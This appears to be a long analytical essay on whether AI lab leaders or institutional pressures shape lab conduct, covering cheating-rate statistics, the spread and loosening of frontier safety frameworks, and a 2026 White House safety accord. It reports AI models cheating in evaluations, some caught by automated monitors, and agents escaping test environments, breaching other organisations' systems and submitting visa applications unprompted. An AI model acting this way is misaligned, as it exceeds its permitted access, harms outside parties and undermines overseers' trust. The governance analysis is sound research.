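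The 56 percent is lower than chance alone would produce on average. Four labs need three dummy variables, and with five scores, random numbers would give an average of 3/4, or 75 percent. Adjusted R-squared is 1 − 0.44 × 4/1, or about −0.76. A share of variance can't be negative, so the 56 percent is meaningless.

The tracker's cheating test covers 20 models. Adding five more gives a slightly better test of whether labs differ. The five are GPT-6.2 Sol at 1.1 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1, Claude Opus 5 at 14.1, Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6 and another Gemini 4 model at 19.5. The lab's share of the variance happens to be 56 percent again. Chance alone would now produce 33 percent on average, and adjusted R-squared rises to 0.34. But under the usual statistical assumptions, a share this large would still appear about 15 percent of the time if the labs did not really differ.

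The result also depends heavily on individual models. Removing Gemini 3.8 Flash raises the lab's share of the variance to 93 percent, while removing Grok 4.7 lowers it to 39 percent. The method fits Grok 4.7 perfectly because it is xAI's only model in the data.

Even a reliable estimate of the lab share would combine the CEO's effect with the effects of the staff, the training methods and everything else that a lab's models have in common. The studies of social responsibility could at least put a rough range on the leaders' part of such a total, but researchers studying the labs can at best estimate the total.

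The total does at least limit how much influence a leader's fixed traits could have. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash came from the same company under the same leaders, yet their cheating rates differ by 55 percentage points. Measurement error is probably much too small to explain that gap, since Faisal gives the margin for Claude Opus 5.5 as 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Something that varies between models within Google, such as their size or training, must matter a great deal.

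The labs ranked differently in an earlier test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, none of which prompted the models to cheat. Because the monitor can miss cases, its figures are lower bounds. In July 2026, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026) reported the results for five models on cybersecurity tasks. The three OpenAI models tried to cheat in 14.1, 12.6 and 11.4 percent of runs, and the two Anthropic models in 9.1 and 7.8 percent.

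It would be risky to infer a leader's character from one set of scores, even when there looks to be a real difference between the labs. The lab accounts for 83 percent of the variance in those five scores, with an adjusted R-squared of 0.77. But OpenAI's models cheated more than Anthropic's in the British test and less in Gray Swan's, and Altman and Amodei were in charge both times. The tests and models were different, so the reversal does not show that either lab changed.

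### Changes under the same leader

Researchers can still learn something from what a company changes while its leader stays. In October 2026, Musk said that SpaceXAI, as xAI was called after SpaceX absorbed it, would be renamed SpaceXSI. President Trump had just called for people to use the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). Musk's personality presumably did not change that week, and a fixed trait cannot by itself explain why a company does something new.

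A leader's fixed traits can, however, influence how the leader responds when circumstances change, and a different chief executive might have kept the old name. The conservative chief executives who cut social responsibility in bad years are a more serious example, because their companies' conduct changed although their values did not. A change under the same leader therefore shows that something besides the leader's fixed traits contributed, but not that those traits were irrelevant.

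Leaders also change their minds. Upper echelons theory allows for this, since experience accumulates, and a lab might drop a policy because its chief executive no longer believes in it. Dated statements can help identify such cases. If a chief executive expressed the new belief months before the policy changed, and other labs kept the old policy, the belief is a plausible cause. A belief first expressed in the announcement of the change could easily be a justification. If several labs change the same policy within weeks without changing leaders, I would look for a shared outside cause before supposing that all the leaders had changed their minds at once. That cause could be competition as easily as institutional pressure.

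### What founders leave behind

A succession would not fully reveal a founder's influence, because founders choose a company's first staff and structure, and these can outlast them. Suppose a founder cares a lot about safety and hires people who do too. Her lab scores 70 for its conduct, while the average lab scores 50. She leaves and an indifferent successor takes over, but the staff carry on much as before and the score only drops to 68. A variance decomposition would compare each leader with the company's average of 69 and find a difference of one point. It would attribute the 19 points between the company's average and the average lab's score to the company, although the founder was responsible for them.

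The standard method could find almost no CEO effect at a company that its first chief executive had shaped almost entirely. If founders influence AI labs mainly through early hiring, replacing one after ten years might change little, while the choice of who starts the next lab, and whom they recruit, could matter a lot.

But founders aren't responsible for everything that dates from a company's early years. The same magazine article retells an episode from Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Altman was seeking money from Microsoft, and some of its executives had agreed to invest, but Bill Gates was not convinced. Gates wanted a research assistant that could read books and understand scientific ideas. OpenAI's researchers decided to train a larger language model on more data, partly to win him over. Large language models later became central to the company, and an analyst would count that focus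 as part of OpenAI's lasting character. Yet it came partly from Altman's talent for raising money, partly from the researchers' work and partly from what a funder wanted. The funder's influence is close to what DiMaggio and Powell meant by coercive pressure.

### Measurements that could work later

Researchers can best prepare by recording labs' conduct before a chief executive leaves. They could track how long each lab tests a model before release, how much of its computing power goes to safety research, and which contracts it turns down. When a lab changes its chief executive, they could compare the change in its conduct with the changes at labs that kept theirs, to control for trends that affect the whole field.

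A single change of chief executive would prove little about whether chief executives affect how AI labs behave. If OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were equally likely to change the most in any given year, the lab with the new chief executive would have a one in five chance of changing the most by luck. The chance of this happening in two separate successions would be one in 25, or 4 percent, which begins to be evidence of an effect.

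Estimating the size of the CEO effect would take far more successions. Suppose each of these five companies had one, and researchers could measure the difference between the two leaders perfectly. If they estimated the variance between leaders at 20, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between 8 and 120. With 50 successions and the same estimate, the range would narrow to between 14 and 31. These five companies will not have 50 successions any time soon, so a proper estimate would have to include smaller AI developers too.

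Researchers may already have a case to practise on at Nvidia, which supplies chips to the labs but is not one itself. According to 中国企业家杂志, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after 33 years, and the finance director, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. The announcement gave no reason, so researchers cannot treat the succession as exogenous. But before the board picks a permanent successor, they could record how Nvidia divides scarce chips among its customers.

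Executives who move between labs offer another comparison, but in AI they rarely move alone. Mustafa Suleyman left Inflection, a start-up he ran, to head Microsoft's consumer AI business in 2024, and most of Inflection's staff went with him. Amodei founded Anthropic with a group of former OpenAI colleagues. If a practice from the first company appears at the second, either the leader or the colleagues who moved too may have brought it. A better test would need leaders who arrived without their old teams, and the earlier research on movers suggests that there will be few of them.

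Forecasts could provide more evidence from the few successions there are. Before a new chief executive starts, two groups of forecasters would put probabilities on specific events, such as whether the lab will publish its test results with its next model. One group would study the lab's finances, regulations and rivals, and the other would also study the new leader's career and past statements. A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. If the lab does publish, a forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 and one of 60 percent scores 0.16. If the second group did reliably better over many questions, that would show that knowing about the leader helps predict what a lab does.

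Registering the forecasts in advance would also prevent people from using managerial discretion to explain any outcome afterwards, but it would not show what caused the change. A board that wants faster releases will probably hire someone known for them, so knowing the new chief executive's name would help forecasters even if the board had made the real decision. Asking both groups again after the board announces its plans but before it names anyone would reduce this problem somewhat.

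### What a single episode can show

Until frontier labs have had more changes of chief executive, the best evidence about them comes from individual episodes. An episode is stronger evidence when its outcome was much more likely under one theory than the other. If an outcome had a 60 percent chance under upper echelons theory and a 20 percent chance under institutional isomorphism, seeing it should triple the odds in favour of upper echelons theory. An outcome with an 80 percent chance under both should leave the odds unchanged, however dramatic it was. These probabilities are judgements, and people who already know the outcome tend to overestimate how likely it was under the theory they prefer.

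The spread of frontier safety frameworks and the White House accord of September 2026 each involved several labs, so they can show whether the labs' conduct became more alike. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms involved one lab and a powerful customer, so it is better evidence of whether a leader can resist pressure. Of these episodes, only the removal of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023 involved a change of leader, and it was over too quickly to show how a different leader would have run the company.

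Famous episodes probably make leaders look more important than they are, because journalists write about a chief executive who defies a government and seldom about the many times a lab did what its rivals were doing. A single refusal shows that refusing was possible, but not how much the labs' ordinary conduct depends on who leads them.

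## The spread of frontier safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

A frontier safety framework is a lab's published policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when they appear. No lab had one before September 2023, but twelve companies did by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, originally proposed such policies.

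Most frameworks consist of if-then promises. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as it stood in 2025, if a model could significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter protections against the model's misuse and theft. If Anthropic could not do so, it would restrict the model's release and pause the training of more capable models.

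### Who moved first

The table lists each adoption with the outside pressure at the time and what the lab's leader had said about catastrophic risk. The "extinction statement" is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war.

| Date | Company | Outside pressure | Leader's earlier position |
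|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promises to the White House in July; British AI summit due in November | Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | The same promises and summit; Anthropic's example | Sam Altman signed it |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Two rivals with frameworks; Seoul AI summit the same month | Demis Hassabis signed it |
| By early 2025 | Meta | Promise made at Seoul, due by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in 2017 |
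| By early 2025 | xAI (draft) | The same promise | Elon Musk signed a 2023 letter asking labs to pause training for six months |
| By early 2025 | Microsoft, Amazon | The same promise | Neither chief executive signed the extinction statement, but Microsoft's chief technology officer did |

The labs' own documents confirm the first two dates. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version to 19 September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is dated 18 December. But OpenAI had already announced its plan on 26 October, in a progress report for the British summit, only about five weeks after Anthropic's first version.

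Concern about catastrophe seems to predict which companies published frameworks first, though the evidence is weak. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection made the same voluntary safety promises to the White House in July 2023. Among the six other than Inflection, only Anthropic and OpenAI had chief executives who signed the extinction statement, and they published the first and second frameworks. There are 15 ways to choose two companies from six, so a random order would put these two first one time in 15. Counting other executives in charge of AI adds Google, which came third, because Hassabis signed. It also adds Microsoft, which came later, because its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed. With four signatories' companies among the six, a random order would give them all of the first three places one time in five.

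Even the one-in-15 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a chief executive's signature is only one of many possible measures of concern. Musk had warned about AI for years, yet xAI published nothing until the same month as Meta. The first two adopters also sold little except frontier AI, while Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had large businesses to protect and other demands on their attention. Meta gave away the weights of its models (the numbers that make up a trained model), which made a promise to withdraw a dangerous model hard to keep. Leaders who feared AI tended to run specialised labs, and six companies are too few to separate the effect of a leader's fear from the effect of specialisation.

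It is harder to tell whether concern stopped mattering once everyone expected a framework, because by the end of May 2024 Microsoft was the only one of the four signatories' companies without one, and one company is too few to compare with the rest. Adoption by companies with little reason of their own to adopt is a better sign that frameworks were gaining legitimacy. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published no framework in the eight months between Anthropic's and the Seoul summit, but all three published one within nine months after the summit.

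At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish a framework, and four more joined later. A public promise with a deadline is a mild form of coercive pressure, and the labs took it seriously enough to report on it. OpenAI (2025), which already had a framework, prepared an update for the Paris summit on what it had done since the earlier summits. Still, METR's count of twelve published frameworks means that at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one by December 2025.

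### How the idea travelled

The wording of the frameworks is some direct evidence of copying. OpenAI's 2023 framework graded risks as low, medium, high or critical, and Microsoft's later framework uses the same four grades. At the medium grade for weapons, both describe a model that helps existing experts create a known threat. At the critical grade, both refer to a "highly dangerous novel threat", a phrase that two companies would be unlikely to arrive at separately.

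This borrowing also followed a business tie. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, and the two had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve the release of models above a certain capability, as OpenAI (2023) explained in its report for the British summit. The tie makes copying a more plausible explanation than a shared response to events, just as a shared director does when two companies act alike. But people who sit on the same board may write down what they have agreed, which is closer to cooperation than to mimicry.

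OpenAI deliberately distanced itself from Anthropic, saying that it avoided the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because a model's abilities can jump without much increase in scale. But two months later, OpenAI praised other organisations in its framework for publishing such policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar ones.

In a February post, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped rivals would copy it in a "race to the top", and counts the similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind as a success. If this is right, some of what the labs now have in common is a result of Amodei's influence, which makes that influence harder to see. But Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and OpenAI gave its promises to the White House as one reason for its framework. OpenAI had also already put GPT-4 through the joint board with Microsoft. It would probably have adopted some kind of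 framework without Anthropic's, though perhaps later and in a different form.

Normative influence came through a small professional circle. METR supplied the concept, and OpenAI's first framework linked to its proposal. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, from 2026, credits METR again and lists the Frontier Model Forum, the large labs' industry body, among its sources of feedback. People also moved between the labs. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, left for Anthropic in May 2024. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, had once sat on OpenAI's board. These careers fit DiMaggio and Powell's account of hiring, but they do not show that anyone carried a particular clause from one lab to another, and both labs already had frameworks when Leike moved.

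### From custom to legal duty

Governments then began to require safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar requirement from January 2027.

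The labs had influenced these laws before they had to comply with them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from a Washington think tank, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes and finds the same four duties in all of them: write a framework, publish it, assess the risks and reduce them. Bills that mirrored what the industry already did became law. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Legislators also dropped compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and RAISE before the governors signed them, although Illinois kept it. CSIS calls this a "coevolution" of governments and companies. The new coercion mostly required the leading labs to do what they had already chosen to do, but it required more of companies that had no framework or ignored the one they had.

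The law did change some of the content, and OpenAI is an unusually clear example. In April 2025 it removed persuasion, such as the use of AI to sway elections, from its Preparedness Framework, a decision that drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* explains that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The EU code requires companies to address harmful manipulation, and the 2026 document that OpenAI wrote to satisfy the code and SB 53 includes it. Altman led the company throughout, so a change of leader cannot explain the difference between the two documents, which comes from whom each was meant to satisfy.

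The threshold for catastrophe differs in the same way. OpenAI's 2023 framework described catastrophic risk as risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or severe harm to many people. The company's document for regulators covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a financial threshold at least a hundred times lower.

Restoring manipulation as a category in the 2026 document may have changed little in practice. The document describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may suit the problem better than testing beforehand. OpenAI had already been watching for influence operations.

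OpenAI and Anthropic each now keep a voluntary framework separate from the one they wrote for regulators. A lab can therefore promise more in its voluntary framework than the law requires, and it can weaken those extra promises without changing the regulatory framework.

### What the frameworks share and where they differ

METR's December 2025 comparison checks the twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve contain safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a process for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds and nine set conditions for halting a release, but eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven include a commitment to test models in a way that brings out their full abilities.

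The twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82 percent. The first three adopters have all nine elements, and the other nine companies average 6.9. Later adopters seem to have taken up less of the idea, but the list of elements may exaggerate the difference. METR first drew it up in August 2024 from the first three adopters' frameworks, so it naturally fits those best.

Even so, the late adopters' frameworks differ from one another, with scores ranging from four to nine, whereas late-adopting hospitals took a standard version of quality management. Cohere, a Canadian company, scored lowest. Its framework focuses more on insecure code and illegal discrimination than on catastrophe.

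The differences among the five main labs follow their leaders in one respect but not in another.

| Lab | Elements (of 9) | Main threats covered in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations |
| OpenAI | 9 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI that improves itself |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | The same weapons as Anthropic; cyber; manipulation; automated AI research; misaligned models |
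| Meta | 9 | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons |
| xAI | 6 | Malicious use, including weapons; loss of control |

The completeness of a company's framework does not match its leader's stated fears about AI. Meta's framework has all nine elements, although its chief executive had mocked talk of doom. xAI's has six, although its chief executive had spread such talk. It lacks conditions for halting development, even though xAI's founder had once asked every lab to pause.

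The threats each framework covers seem to reflect the company's leaders more. Meta's framework covers people who misuse AI but leaves out AI that escapes control or automates its own development. xAI's includes loss of control as one of its two main categories. Upper echelons theory would predict this difference, since it holds that executives' experience and values filter what they regard as a danger. But Microsoft and Amazon both included automated AI research, though neither company's chief executive was a signatory. The views of senior researchers could also explain the pattern, as Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, was a well-known sceptic of such risks.

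The frameworks have similar layouts, but their thresholds differ in important ways. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already gives good instructions for making a nerve agent, a new model that does the same would still cross OpenAI's threshold, because the comparison is fixed in 2021. Meta could argue that its own model enabled nothing new. Unlike most of the others, xAI relies heavily on numerical benchmark scores.

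*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta with international standards for managing risk. It found that the frameworks are broadly similar in structure but differ in their terms, processes and lines of responsibility. Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer, while OpenAI uses a Safety Advisory Group and Google a council. Anthropic and Microsoft mention feedback from outside experts. OpenAI goes further on paper, referring to outside parties who test its models and safeguards.

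Ziosi and colleagues suggest that corporate structure may explain some of these differences, because frontier AI is the main product at Anthropic and OpenAI but one of many at Google, Microsoft and Meta. This explanation comes from neither theory. A new chief executive at Google would inherit the same wide range of products and probably still need a council.

The frameworks also share gaps. Ziosi and colleagues found that they often leave out what counts as a risk, why thresholds are set where they are, and how a test result translates into the likelihood of harm. Most lack a clear commitment to give the work enough people and money. Older standards in aviation and medicine routinely cover these matters, so the labs could have borrowed from them, but they seem to have looked mainly at one another, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect in a young field with few models to copy. The immature science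 of testing AI would explain the missing justification for thresholds, but not the missing commitments on staff and money.

Nearly all of the frameworks leave the hardest decisions to senior management. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive would make the day-to-day decisions under the first version of its framework. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the "ultimate determination" on whether a model was far enough below a threshold. Two labs with nearly identical frameworks could therefore release very different models, because the documents standardise the question leaders must answer, and those leaders may answer it differently.

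### Room to lower the bar

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI gave itself a way to relax its safeguards. It wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Under the framework itself, OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm the release, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, which it said was a way to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

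That condition would slow such a race without preventing it. Suppose three labs have safeguards worth 80 points and a fourth releases a dangerous model with safeguards worth 40. One lab could drop to 41 and still be more protective than the fourth, and the other two could follow under their own clauses. All four would then be within a point of one another, a very strong convergence driven by rivals and not by any regulator or profession. The only other obstacle is the condition about overall risk, and the lab that wants to relax its safeguards judges whether that condition is met.

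Anthropic had written a similar exception first. Williams and Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research institute. In 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version widened it to cover cases where any developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. OpenAI's clause came six months later. The exception seems to have spread between labs much as the frameworks had, although the two companies faced the same rivals and could have thought of it separately.

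In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its general commitment to pause. The 2025 version of its policy said Anthropic would "pause training" if a new model matched one whose security it could not yet guarantee. The new version commits Anthropic to keeping its existing protections whatever others do, but makes stronger ones, such as security against the most capable states, recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

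Anthropic gave several reasons, and they point to different kinds of pressure:

- The policy describes a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. This is competitive pressure.
- The accompanying post blames an "anti-regulatory political climate". Here the trouble is too little coercive pressure, since a law that bound every lab would have removed the cost of going first.
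- The tests turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory trials did not show that it was high either.
- Some of the requirements may be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which says that the highest level of security is "currently not possible".

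Competition is the most important factor in this list. OpenAI's framework gives a slightly different reason, which is that a rival's unsafe release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much good OpenAI's own safeguards could do. It does not mention losing customers or falling behind. This is an argument from futility, although it supports the same policy that a company worried about market share would want.

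Anthropic's exceptions of 2023 and 2024 show that it had worried about less careful rivals well before the decision, so it did not invent that reason afterward. Karnofsky (2026) makes the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite. He concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

Legal risk may also have been a motive. Since January 2026, Californian law has required large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, which makes it legally riskier to promise something they cannot do. Anthropic removed its most demanding promises in February 2026. It did not cite the law as a reason, and it has a separate document for regulators, which makes this motive less likely, but such laws do give labs an incentive to promise less.

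Altman and Amodei led their companies before and after these changes, so their fixed traits alone cannot explain what changed. Institutional pressure to have a framework was growing through SB 53 and the EU code, but nobody required a lab to keep a promise to stop development when stopping would put it at a disadvantage. Both labs kept their frameworks and loosened the commitment that would have set them back most against competitors.

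Anthropic's new policy also ties its conduct to that of its rivals. If it has strong evidence that a competitor reduces an important risk better at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match them. If all its competitors can show that their most capable models are safe, it will delay its own until it can do the same. The policy therefore commits Anthropic to copying its peers, but only where they do better on safety. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some may cite its change as an excuse to drop their own promises to halt. METR's figure of eight frameworks with conditions for halting development provides a baseline for checking whether that happens.

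### Practice behind the documents

The clearest case of a lab following its framework came in May 2025, when Anthropic activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, against chemical and biological weapons. These included programs that scan what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic says it developed them to comply with its policy, and that it applied safeguards when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company that only wanted to appear to have a policy could have used that uncertainty as a reason to wait.

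But in the same month Anthropic narrowed the security standard that it was about to meet. Version 2.2 of the policy, dated 14 May, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with access to the systems that run the model. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of users and not from theft by a few employees, which may well be true. Researchers could detect decoupling in share buybacks by counting the shares. It is harder to detect here because a lab can keep its conduct in line with its policy by changing either one, as this revision shows.

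In October 2024 Anthropic also disclosed on its policy page that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and others lacked the required safety margin (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the danger minimal. In its revised policy, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led to rushed work.

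We would expect organisations that decouple their formal policies from their practices to avoid inspection, but the evidence for this is mixed. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in governing the company, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped sharing fully unredacted reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance and promised to share them with at least 200 employees instead, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

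Evidence on OpenAI comes more from journalists. The Decoder noted that OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025, shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The update describes more automated testing to keep up with more frequent releases. The framework sets no minimum length for reviews, so shorter reviews do not necessarily violate it. This makes the evidence for decoupling weak and the evidence for competition somewhat better.

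A lab could also follow its framework fully and still become less safe. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that this is the more likely danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept of normalised deviance to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, and nobody thought they were breaking the rules. Eventually, people who urged caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe.

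Barkett and colleagues find the same pattern in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and trace it to four mechanisms. Pressure to produce makes safety work look like delay. People take past success as proof of safety. The division of labour keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Overseers grow too close to those they oversee. Barkett and colleagues see all four at AI labs, which write, apply and enforce their own frameworks. They also point to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

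The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. All three historical cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases cannot show how often such drift ends that way. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it examined. If the dynamics are that common, organisations that have them must usually avoid catastrophe, and finding them at a lab tells us little about its risk of catastrophe. The paper does not measure any lab's conduct over time.

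One sequence of events at Anthropic fits the theory rather well. On 10 February 2026 the company said that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models. Two weeks later the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

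According to the theory of normalised deviance, insiders do not notice their standards drifting, but Anthropic announced the change, gave its reasons and had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model in question. The labs' own changelogs are therefore a poor place to look for such drift. Outsiders could test for it by applying each lab's oldest published thresholds to its newest models and counting how many would have triggered a pause under the original rules.

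## The White House safety accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose title uses the president's preferred term for AI. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed in place of Sam Altman. The companies all made the same promises on the same day, whereas safety frameworks had spread from lab to lab over more than two years.

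Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that the companies agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
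3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time, but the accord carries no penalties and originally had no deadlines. Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026).

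### Models that broke into other systems

The promise about hacking followed incidents at three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. Meta's disclosure came in early August, after the first ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

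The labs may have disclosed the incidents because they were copying one another's openness, because they wanted to stay out of legal trouble, or because each had run into the same problem. Each explanation predicts different timing for the disclosures.

| Explanation | When labs find incidents | When labs disclose them |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | At scattered times, some long before | Soon after a rival's disclosure |
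| Legal caution | At any time | Within a reporting deadline |
| Separate discovery | At about the same time, as models reach similar abilities | When each lab finishes investigating, whatever its rivals do |

The timing of OpenAI's disclosures does not look like prompt legal reporting. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). California's SB 53 gives labs 15 days to report critical safety incidents, though it may not cover cases like these.

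Delays of several months could reflect either copying or slow investigations. Meta being last is weak evidence for either explanation, since one of the three labs had to be. A lab might also have searched its records because a rival had found something, in which case the discovery itself would be partly due to imitation. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to know when each lab first learned of each incident.

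Google and xAI were not among the three companies Mascellino listed. Some of their agents cheated far more often than OpenAI's or Anthropic's in Gray Swan's later tests, so it would be risky to assume they had nothing to disclose. A count of disclosures partly measures how willing a lab is to look for problems and talk about them.

Disclosures made since October are weaker evidence of copying, because the government began to demand them. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reported that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman, and that this prompted the first action by a new White House task force on AI. The task force then told all the labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

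### Six signatures and several opinions

The people who signed had taken very different positions on how dangerous AI is.

| Company | Position of its leader |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei signed the 2023 extinction statement and is the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the same statement, and said on the day of the accord that OpenAI sometimes chooses not to train a model |
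| xAI | Musk signed the 2023 letter asking labs to pause training for six months |
| Google | Pichai did not sign the extinction statement, although Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, did |
| Meta | Zuckerberg called doomsday talk "pretty irresponsible" in 2017 |
| Nvidia | Huang said at the White House that trust and innovation do not conflict |

Some of these positions are old, and remarks made beside a president are a poor guide to private beliefs. Still, the leaders disagreed even on the day of the accord. Amodei told reporters that the technology has "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the accord only "a start", whereas Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution"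 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

Coercive pressure would explain why people who disagree signed the same accord. The federal government can cause trouble for any of these companies, as its dispute with Anthropic had already shown. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration opposes regulation but intervenes with one company at a time, without clear rules. Companies that do not know what will anger the government have good reason to accept a harmless request.

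But the request seems to have come from one of the companies. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. He was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped gather support. Two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that administration officials also helped shape the text.

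Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both have a lot to lose from a quarrel with the government, so it is odd that they could decline if the pressure to sign was strong. Perhaps nobody pressed them because they were not the intended signatories, but Nvidia signed even though it is mainly a chip maker.

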